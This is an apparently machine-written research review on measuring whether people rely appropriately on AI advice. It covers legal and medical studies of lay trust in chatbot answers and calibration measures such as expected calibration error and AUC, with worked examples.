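# Measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice in high-stakes decisions

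## What appropriate reliance on AI advice means

Appropriate reliance on AI advice means following the advice when that is the better choice and rejecting it when it is not. The idea grew out of research on automation, in which psychologists and engineers asked why operators sometimes left a failing machine in control and sometimes refused to use a good one. Researchers in human-computer interaction now study the same problem in people who receive a recommendation from software and make the final decision themselves, such as a doctor reading a scan, a judge setting bail, or someone asking a chatbot about chest pain or an eviction notice.

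Policymakers often defend the use of AI in high-stakes decisions by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that this safeguard works only if the person overrides wrong recommendations and leaves right ones alone, and that people in experiments often fail to do so. Some over-rely on AI, following advice they should have rejected, while others under-rely on it, rejecting advice they should have followed. There is disagreement about whether to judge what they should have done by the outcome or by the information available at the time. Most experimenters use the outcome. They fix a correct answer for each case, known as the ground truth, and score both the advice and the decision against it.

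### Trust, reliance, compliance and understanding

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is what the person then does. Drawing on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Trust therefore influences reliance without determining it. Schoeffer and colleagues go further and argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the decision. For example, a patient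 with little faith in a chatbot may still follow its recommendation because the clinic is closed. Measuring reliance therefore requires a record of people's decisions, which a questionnaire about trust cannot replace.

Lee and See describe both kinds of failure. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Automation researchers call these failures misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

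Lee and See also describe three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a machine. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. Suppose a chatbot is right about common drugs 95 times in 100 and about rare diseases 60 times in 100. Someone who trusts it equally on both subjects may be about right on average but still accept far too much of its advice on rare diseases. Studies of AI advice usually use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between how confident people are that advice is right and how often it is right. They use "discrimination" for the ability to tell good advice from bad, regardless of how willing a person is to follow advice in general.

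Below, compliance means following advice without assessing the reasons for it. Older work on alarms uses the word in a different sense, which goes back to Meyer (2004), *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In that sense, compliance is the operator's response when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the response when it stays silent. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, come closer to the modern use by distinguishing blind from verified compliance. A person who leaves as soon as a smoke detector sounds complies blindly, while one who looks for smoke first shows verified compliance. In their experiment, 41 students kept a drifting circle centred on a screen while an imperfect aid warned of threats in a set of photographs. The students could switch screens to check the photographs, though this hurt their tracking. On average, they reported a threat without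 checking on 29% of alarms in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25.

Those students could check the advice against a photograph whenever they liked. Someone with advice about a contract or a tumour usually has no such direct check. To judge the advice, they would have to understand why it holds, well enough to notice when it would not. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding is impractical, as it is for most lay people with a medical or legal question.

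People can find AI advice clear without understanding it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) gave 274 participants AI advice with different kinds of explanation or none. Explanations that included examples of similar cases appeared to make the system's predictions easier to interpret, but participants also followed wrong advice more often when given them. Agreeing with advice can also hinder understanding. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

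### Four outcomes, and why a follow rate says so little

When advice is either right or wrong and a person either follows or rejects it, four outcomes are possible.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the decision has only two options, both kinds of appropriate reliance (accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice) produce a correct decision, and the other two combinations produce an error. With more options, appropriate reliance can still end in an error, because a person can reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose a different wrong one.

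Many studies report how often people follow AI advice, but we can learn almost nothing from that rate alone about whether their reliance is appropriate. Suppose 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right, and three people each follow exactly 80 of the 100.

| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells good advice from bad | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
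| Cannot tell them apart (expected result) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Rejects only good advice | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

The follow rate is the same, but the number of correct decisions ranges from 60 to 100. Schoeffer and colleagues work through the same problem with advice that is right 70% of the time. A person who follows 70% of it can be correct anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, and would be correct 58% of the time if they couldn't tell which recommendations were right.

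They also give the general rule for a person who cannot discriminate. If *a* is the share of advice that is right and *f* the share the person follows, the expected share of correct decisions in a two-option task is

*a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*).

For *a* = *f* = 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Someone who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and who accepts 80% of advice that is 80% reliable, therefore gets 68 out of 100 decisions right, compared with 80 if they had followed all of it. As long as the advice is right more than half the time, the proportion of correct decisions rises with *f* and reaches its maximum, *a*, when the person follows everything. Matching the follow rate to the advice's accuracy helps only if the person has some idea which advice to reject.

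The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" also have two meanings. Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" for a follow rate above the accuracy of the advice and "under-reliance" for a rate below it. By that definition, none of the three people in the table over-relies or under-relies. This report follows the more common practice of counting decision by decision, by which the last of the three over-relies 20 times and under-relies 20 times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the confusion by defining reliance as the probability of following the advice and treating the ability to tell cases apart separately.

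Final accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can improve while discrimination does not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right on 75% of them. One group (the sparse condition) saw only the overall verdict. Another (the rich condition) also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with an explanation for each. Participants decided correctly 61.8% of the time in the sparse condition and 66.9% in the rich one, but this gain alone does not show that discrimination improved.

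The four cells make the richer display look less helpful. People who saw it followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%). The gap between those two rates, a rough gauge of discrimination, was 12.8 points with the richer display and 11.6 with the other. Across all four groups in the experiment, only the change on right advice was statistically detectable. Accuracy rose because people agreed more with a system that was usually right, and both groups would have reached 75% by accepting every verdict. Mishra and colleagues nonetheless use "appropriate reliance" to mean final accuracy. That is defensible in a two-option task, where following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are the only ways to decide correctly, but a reader who sees only final accuracy could easily mistake more deference for better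 judgement.

Extra information does not always work this way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, explanations written by a language model produced both the highest agreement with correct answers and the highest recovery from the AI's errors. The paper recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect output separately. Otherwise, the LSAT and used-car results would both appear only as higher accuracy.

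### Why weighty advice is hard to study

Mishra and colleagues chose used cars for their experiment because people with ordinary buying experience can judge a price for themselves. Researchers lose this advantage when they move to medicine or law, where lay people cannot check a drug interaction or a limitation period in the same way and have to rely on whatever cues are available. Cues can mislead people even in a familiar domain. In the car study, participants were more likely to accept the advice when they saw that the photograph-based and detail-based verdicts agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to correctness.

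Serious errors are also rare, at least in systems good enough for people to use. In the car study, 960 of the 3,840 decisions involved wrong advice because the researchers had set the error rate at 25%. At an error rate of 1%, there would have been about 38 such decisions, and roughly 85% of participants, with 16 cases each, would never have met an error. Raising the rate artificially gives researchers enough errors to analyse, but people also respond to reliability. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people quickly came to over-rely on high-performing automation and under-relied when its reliability was low. A study with a 25% error rate may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat advice that is wrong 1% of the time.

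Measuring appropriate reliance also requires knowing the right answer, which can be hard to establish. Three independent car experts could determine the right answer for each listing in advance. But a diagnosis may take months to confirm, and if a client follows advice not to sue, nobody learns whether the lawsuit would have succeeded. For personal and moral questions, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* observes, there may be no single correct answer.

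Real stakes are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Participants in the car study received £2.50 whatever they decided, and researchers can't ethically let a volunteer go without treatment to find out whether they would follow a chatbot's advice to stay at home. The lack of real stakes probably matters a good deal, because incentives change how carefully people check. Casolin and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants engaged more with explanations when good performance earned them more. It is harder to tell whether low-stakes experiments overestimate or underestimate how much people defer to AI. People with a lot to lose may check more carefully, but if they can't check, fear could just as easily make them defer.

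### What researchers have measured so far

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments that measure appropriate reliance through people's decisions. They searched two databases for work published since 2018, got 729 results, and kept 22 studies. Many of the excluded studies measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or switching towards its advice, without separating good advice from bad. The review left out preprints and may have excluded studies that call the same thing "appropriate trust". Most of the 22 studies come from human-computer interaction venues, so the review covers that field well but covers others, such as clinical research, less well.

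Raees and Papangelis find three views of what the researchers are trying to measure:

- The traditional view, in 10 studies, compares the final decision with the advice, and counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance.
- The appropriateness view, also in 10, starts from the person's own first answer, and asks whether they switch to right advice after a wrong start and hold on to a right answer against wrong advice.
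- The dominance view, in 2, asks how strongly the technology pulls people away from their own judgement, and whether the pull helps or harms them.

The traditional view counts a match with the advice as reliance, even when the person would have given the same answer alone. This is Casolin and colleagues' main objection to it. Most researchers respond with a sequential design, in which participants answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. Of the 22 studies, 20 use this design and four use a concurrent one, in which participants see the case and the advice together and answer once (two studies use both). A sequential design does not fully solve the problem, because reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer already agrees with the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

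The participants and tasks are a bigger concern for high-stakes decisions. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, who complete small online tasks for pay. Seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so the harm from ignoring good advice gets less attention. Four studies used a medical or criminal-justice task, such as diagnosis or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The other tasks included hotel reviews, bird identification and mazes, and no study had a lay person ask for legal advice. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have developed these measures mainly on classification tasks with a fixed right answer, where the participant accepts or rejects a single output. But a chatbot's reply to a medical question may contain both sound and unsound recommendations, and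 a person can follow some of them and not others.

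## Willingness to act on legal and medical advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed 288 lay people answers to legal questions, some written by lawyers and some by ChatGPT. They asked 178 of them how confident they would feel acting on the answers, and asked the other 110 who had written each one. The first question measures stated willingness to act, which is easy to collect and can be used for situations that researchers could not ethically create, such as a threatened eviction, but does not record what people actually do.

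### Lawyers against ChatGPT

The researchers prepared 18 short questions under UK law, six each on traffic, planning and property, inspired by real questions from a Reddit forum. In one, a landlord who had agreed to a dog now threatened eviction over a "no pets" clause. Three UK lawyers, one per field, wrote answers of about a paragraph each without seeing ChatGPT-4o's answers.

Each participant read all 18 questions, nine with a lawyer's answer and nine with ChatGPT's. After each answer, they rated the statement "In the described situation, I would feel confident acting on the advice provided" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Everyone knew that some answers came from lawyers and others from a language model. In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants also saw the source of each answer. The second experiment repeated the condition without source labels with new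 participants.

| | ChatGPT's answers | Lawyers' answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Experiment 1, source disclosed (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |

When the source was hidden, people preferred ChatGPT's answers in both experiments, though not by much. The average difference, divided by the standard deviation of participants' individual differences, was 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second. If the individual differences follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave ChatGPT the higher average.

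With the source disclosed, the difference between the ratings for ChatGPT's advice and the lawyers' was too small to detect. Both were rated higher than in the hidden-source group, ChatGPT by 0.19 and the lawyers by 0.56, so this was not because people marked ChatGPT down. The evidence that disclosure changed the gap is weak (*p* = 0.04, Bayes factor about 1.6), so it would be premature to conclude that people defer to a lawyer once they know the advice came from one. A Bayes factor of 1.6 means that the ratings were only 1.6 times as likely if disclosure changes the gap as if it does not.

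The replication recruited new participants but showed them the same 36 answers. It therefore shows that people consistently prefer these particular ChatGPT answers to the ones written by these three lawyers. The result could differ with other questions or other lawyers.

### Telling a lawyer's text from ChatGPT's

In a third experiment, 110 new participants read the same texts and judged whether a lawyer or a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had written them. The scale ran from 1 ("Definitely LLM generated") to 6 ("Definitely lawyer generated").

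Counting correct judgements on the lawyers' texts alone would be misleading, because a person who believes that lawyers wrote everything would get all of them right. Schneiders and colleagues therefore used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection theory. Suppose, for example, that a participant gives the nine lawyers' texts ratings of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and ChatGPT's nine texts ratings of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5.

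1. Choose a cut-off on the scale, and treat every text with a rating at or above it as one she attributes to a lawyer.
2. Work out the hit rate, which is the share of the lawyers' texts that reach the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ChatGPT's texts that do.
3. Repeat this for every cut-off.
4. Plot each hit rate (vertical axis) against its false-alarm rate (horizontal axis), and join the points, starting from the corner where both are zero. The line is the ROC curve.
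5. Measure the area under the curve, or AUC.

| Ratings that count as "lawyer" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 1 of 9 (0.11) | 0 of 9 (0.00) |
| 5 and above | 3 of 9 (0.33) | 2 of 9 (0.22) |
| 4 and above | 5 of 9 (0.56) | 4 of 9 (0.44) |
| 3 and above | 7 of 9 (0.78) | 6 of 9 (0.67) |
| 2 and above | 8 of 9 (0.89) | 8 of 9 (0.89) |
| All ratings | 9 of 9 (1.00) | 9 of 9 (1.00) |

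A more intuitive way to reach her AUC of 0.59 is to compare the texts in pairs. Nine texts by lawyers and nine by ChatGPT make 81 pairs with one of each. She rates the lawyer's text higher in 40 pairs, ChatGPT's higher in 26, and the two the same in 15. Counting each tie as half gives 47.5 out of 81, or 0.59. The AUC is thus the chance that a randomly chosen lawyer's text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen ChatGPT text, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell them apart and 1 for someone who always can. An AUC of 0.59 does not mean that a person identifies 59% of the texts correctly.

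The table also shows why the AUC separates discrimination from a general tendency to favour one answer. Suppose two people perceive the same differences between the texts as she does but must answer "lawyer" or "ChatGPT". A suspicious person says "lawyer" only where she would give a 5 or 6, and a trusting one says it wherever she would give a 3 or higher. The trusting person recognises 78% of the lawyers' texts, against 33% for the suspicious one, but also attributes 67% of ChatGPT's texts to lawyers, against 22%. These differences come from their thresholds, so the two people sit at different points on the same curve. The area under that curve depends only on how a person's ratings order the texts. Someone who gives every text a 6 has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, and an AUC of 0.5.

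As a group, the 110 real participants did clearly better than chance, with a mean AUC of 0.59. Individual scores are much less informative, because random guessing on nine texts of each kind produces AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The standard deviation across participants was 0.18, so much of the spread between them was probably noise.

Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people in the first two experiments may have partly recognised the source when it was hidden, and may have raised the lawyers' ratings when it was disclosed because they felt they ought to trust a human. This is possible, but an AUC of 0.59 means that most people would have been only slightly better than chance at telling who wrote what. Recognising ChatGPT's style is also a different skill from recognising its mistakes. The same curve can measure the second skill if correct answers replace the lawyers'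 texts, as in studies that compare people's confidence in a chatbot with its accuracy.

### Does a preference amount to overtrust?

Schneiders and colleagues discuss their results under the heading of "overtrust". They did not grade the answers, and they describe accuracy as "inconsequential" for their purpose. Accuracy does not matter for measuring which texts people prefer, but it does for measuring overtrust, which means trusting advice more than it deserves. The ratings alone do not show whether people were right to prefer ChatGPT's answers, because that depends on whether those answers were better than the lawyers'.

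Readers also cannot tell from the means whether participants noticed errors. If two thirds of ChatGPT's answers were sound, the published mean of 7.23 could come from participants giving 7.23 to sound and unsound answers alike, a complete failure to discriminate. It could also come from participants giving 8.23 to the sound answers and 5.23 to the unsound ones.

The paper's examples suggest that grading the answers would have mattered. One homeowner wanted to build a coloured metal fence, but the council insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The planning lawyer said that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build. In another case, the question contained a garbled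 name for a traffic statute. ChatGPT repeated the name and described an offence of unnecessary obstruction, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to and described a different offence. These examples show that the two sources sometimes disagreed about what to do, but two examples are too few to judge the quality of all 18 answers.

The texts also differed in length and readability, which are unrelated to accuracy. The lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and ChatGPT's 124. ChatGPT's were harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on the Lix scale, which rises with sentence length and the share of long words. The researchers reasonably kept these differences because matching the texts would have made them less realistic. But people may have preferred brevity or taken difficult language as a sign of quality, as Schneiders and colleagues suggest. Three of ChatGPT's answers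 also opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these phrases for the third experiment, in which participants had to guess the source, but not for the first two, in which participants rated their willingness to act.

The meaning of a high rating is also somewhat uncertain. All three ChatGPT answers printed in full in the paper recommend getting legal help, but only one of the three matching lawyers' answers does. Someone who feels confident acting on a chatbot's advice to see a solicitor is hardly over-relying on it. If the other 15 pairs are similar, part of ChatGPT's lead could just reflect willingness to get a second opinion.

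The experiments therefore support the conclusion that people who did not know the source felt slightly more confident acting on ChatGPT's answers. The researchers went further in a popular article, which the website Stuff republished. They described participants as "more willing to rely on" the AI's advice and warned that people might prefer it to a lawyer's without questioning its accuracy. They also presented complex language as a reason for the preference the study found, although the paper mentions it only as a possibility for future work to test.

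### Medical answers with accuracy labels

Unlike the legal study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included grades of the advice. It was later published in *NEJM AI* as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The researchers took 150 patients' questions, with doctors' replies, from the telemedicine site HealthTap and used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to generate a second reply to each question. In one pair printed in the paper, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, and the doctor answered no, but GPT-3's reply was that it might help.

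Four physicians judged whether all the information in each AI reply was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers combined the four votes and labelled 56% of the replies high accuracy and 44% low accuracy. They chose 30 of each kind and 30 doctors' replies for three experiments with about 100 participants each. In the second experiment, 96 people each rated ten replies without knowing who had written them.

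| | Doctors' replies | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that participants called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The first two columns suggest, as the legal study did, that people like AI answers at least as much as professional ones. The last two columns are more useful. Participants called 87% of the low-accuracy replies valid, only eight percentage points fewer than the high-accuracy ones, and their willingness to follow the advice was just 0.15 points lower on a five-point scale. Both comparisons require replies labelled for accuracy.

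These differences were not statistically detectable (*p* = 0.12 for validity, 0.16 for trustworthiness and 0.18 for completeness), and willingness to follow the advice did not differ detectably among the three kinds of reply. But all of these differences went in the right direction, and with only 30 replies of each kind the experiment could easily have missed a small real one. It is safer to conclude that people discriminated weakly than that they could not discriminate at all. Unlike the legal study, Shekar and colleagues treated the replies, as well as the participants, as a sample from a larger population, which gave them better grounds for generalising to other medical questions.

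The accuracy labels are rough. "Maybe" meant that the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, and a reply with three votes of "maybe" and one "yes" was labelled low accuracy. Some of these replies may therefore have contained no clear error, and following them need not have been a mistake. The physicians also knew that they were grading an AI. In a separate comparison, physicians who knew the source rated AI replies as less accurate than doctors' replies, while physicians who did not know it found no significant difference. The labels may therefore partly reflect a bias against AI, in addition to the usual disagreement among experts. If they do, the participants' failure to give the low-accuracy replies lower ratings looks less serious.

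Shekar and colleagues also conclude that participants would seek unnecessary medical attention. The evidence for this is weaker, because the physicians never judged whether the imagined patients needed it, and the ratings did not differ detectably among the three kinds of reply.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to current chatbots. The researchers expect their findings to carry over, because newer models also produce false information. The 44% share of low-accuracy replies is certainly out of date. The comparison between good and bad replies goes out of date more slowly, since the researchers chose the mix of replies themselves, but it still depends on what the errors look like. GPT-3's replies averaged a little over 40 words. A newer chatbot may make fewer mistakes but surround them with several paragraphs of correct detail, which could make them harder for a lay reader to notice.

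### From a rating to an action

Participants in both studies rated an imagined action, and those in the medical study were also told to imagine that they were asking their own doctor. When they gave an AI reply a 4 out of 5, they were rating advice they pictured as coming from a doctor, so the score is a poor measure of willingness to follow a chatbot.

The stated source of advice can also affect how much people trust it without detectably changing their willingness to follow it. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, participants saw replies labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. They rated the trustworthiness of high-accuracy AI replies at 4.55 under the "doctor" label and 4.10 under the "AI" label. Their willingness to follow the replies was 4.14 and 3.93, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits Lee and See's account, in which trust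 is only one influence on what people do.

Experiments in which people rate one paragraph at a time also leave out the other help people can get. The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK about what they had done, an approach that JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* contrasts with asking hypothetical questions. According to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 1,428 of them had been through a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those had used a chatbot. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on AI alone. Others also turned to search engines, government websites, advice centres or family. Some used the chatbot to check their lawyer's advice or put it into plain language. However, the survey does not establish whether people followed the chatbot's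 advice or whether the advice was right.

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 first-person Reddit accounts of using AI for a real legal problem. About 17% described checking the advice independently, such as against another model, a legal source or a professional. In about 20%, the writer put the advice to a Reddit community while there was still time to change course. Most accounts mentioned neither. Owens and colleagues conclude that people commonly act on AI advice because it looks lawyer-like and feels reassuring, but acknowledge that some may check without saying so, which makes their figure for unverified action an upper bound. JUSTICE's survey suggests that the true figure could be well below that bound, although consulting a second source is not the same as using it to check the first. People also choose which stories to post and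 report the outcomes themselves, so the accounts may not be representative.

Researchers can get closer to behaviour in the clinic. In the healthcare experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), some physicians' patients had access to a chatbot before their consultations. These physicians reported better-informed patients and smoother communication, but also adherence to medical advice that was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. Ratings of the chatbot's answers could not have revealed this effect on real patients, because it concerns how they treat their doctor's advice afterwards. However, the finding rests on physicians' impressions, and the same physicians' estimates of the share of their patients who used AI were well above the rate in the chatbot's logs. They may have been counting other AI tools too.

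### Redesigning the legal study with graded advice

Researchers could start without recruiting new participants, because Schneiders and colleagues have published all 18 questions, both answers to each and every individual rating. A panel of lawyers could grade the 36 answers. They should not know who wrote each answer, because the physicians in the medical study were biased. The panel should judge whether a client who followed the answer would end up worse off than one who followed the correct law, and should set aside answers on which its members cannot agree. Across the first two experiments, 64 people who did not know the source rated each answer. Researchers could use these ratings to calculate an AUC for telling good advice from bad, treating sound answers as the signal. The main risk is that ChatGPT's 18 answers contain too few bad ones to analyse.

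A new experiment could avoid that problem. Researchers would collect several answers to each question from both lawyers and a current chatbot, and the panel would pick one sound and one unsound answer from each source, matched as closely as possible in length and readability. Plausible unsound answers should not be hard to find. Researchers at the Open University found that chatbots' answers to legal questions were well written but sometimes missed important law or explained it incorrectly, and that lay people would struggle to notice these errors. Each participant would see one of the four answers to each question, without its source. If people prefer the chatbot's answers whether or not they are sound, its style is persuading them. If they prefer sound answers from either source, they can tell sound answers from unsound ones.

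Participants should also make a choice after each rating. In the fence case, they could build the fence, comply with the council or see a solicitor. The choice would still be hypothetical, but researchers could score it as right or wrong. With the solicitor as a separate option, they would not count caution as reliance on the chatbot. Another group should choose without advice, to show how many people would have made the same mistake on their own.

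## Confidence in a chatbot's answers compared with their accuracy

The most direct way to test whether people trust a chatbot as much as its accuracy warrants is to ask them how likely its answers are to be right. If someone gives each of 50 answers an 80% chance of being right, about 40 of them should be right, and researchers who know the correct answers can count how many were. A rating of 4 out of 5 for willingness to follow medical advice can't be checked this way, because it doesn't correspond to any particular rate of error.

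Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared 301 people's confidence in answers from three language models with the accuracy of those answers. They also compared people's confidence in each answer with a measure of the model's own confidence, which users do not normally see. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, in 2025.

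### Calibration curves and calibration error

To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort confidence judgements into bands, then plot the share of correct answers in each band (vertical axis) against the band's average confidence (horizontal axis). If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

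Suppose a woman judges 100 answers, of which 63 are right.

| Her confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20 | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 50% to 80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Above 80% | 50 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |

The last column adds up to 15 points, or 0.15. This is her expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

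ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total.

Her average confidence is 74%, 11 points above the answers' actual accuracy of 63%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is larger because it averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so her underconfidence in the lowest band does not cancel her overconfidence elsewhere. An ECE alone therefore does not show whether someone trusts a chatbot too much or too little.

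### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Ana gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so her AUC (the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one) is 0.5. Ben gives every right answer 95% and every wrong answer 85%. His AUC is 1, but his ECE is 0.37, mostly because he is 85 points too confident about the 40 wrong answers.

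If both follow any answer they think is more than 80% likely to be right, Ana follows none and Ben follows all 100. Ben's problem is easier to fix. He makes no mistakes once he learns to reject any answer he rates below 90%, but Ana can't reject the wrong answers without rejecting the right ones too.

Neither measure can replace the other. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it cannot show whether they are calibrated, as *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) notes about medical AI. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it may not show which is lacking. Ana's score of 0.24 is better than Ben's 0.29, although only Ben can tell right answers from wrong ones.

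The ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bands. If a single band from 80% to 100% held all of Ben's judgements, their average confidence would be 91% and their accuracy 60%, so his ECE would fall to 0.31. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that the ECE can be too low, but they consider this a minor problem when the aim is to compare conditions.

### The gap between people's confidence and the model's

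A language model produces text by calculating probabilities for what comes next. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability of the letter the model chose, from A to D, as its confidence. For trivia questions, they prompted the model to classify its own answer as true or false and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that runs from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered the trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 answers from one model, with explanations but without its confidence scores, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations and the other 179 saw versions with different wording and length.

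| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

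Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the calibration gap for calibration error and the discrimination gap for AUC. The discrimination gap is the firmer finding, at 0.14 to 0.19 for all three models. With default explanations, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as participants in the legal study distinguished lawyers' texts from ChatGPT's. The models' internal probabilities were much better indicators of which answers were doubtful, but the text conveyed little of this information to people.

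The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions but only 0.024 for the trivia. On the trivia, the total errors were similar but in opposite directions, since GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident and people still tended to be overconfident.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, so the experiment had more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would have had an ECE of 0.22, worse than the group's 0.165. People whose expectations were reasonable for ordinary trivia could therefore look overconfident here. The choice of questions is a smaller problem for the AUC, which does not depend directly on the share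 of correct answers.

### What wording and length do

For the second group, the researchers prompted each model to write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

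People's confidence rose with each increase in an explanation's stated certainty. However, changing the stated certainty sometimes changed the reasoning too. In one physics problem, a short "not sure" explanation began with doubt about the correct answer, A, and ended with the claim that D was correct. People who lost confidence after reading it were responding to its reasoning as well as its uncertain tone.

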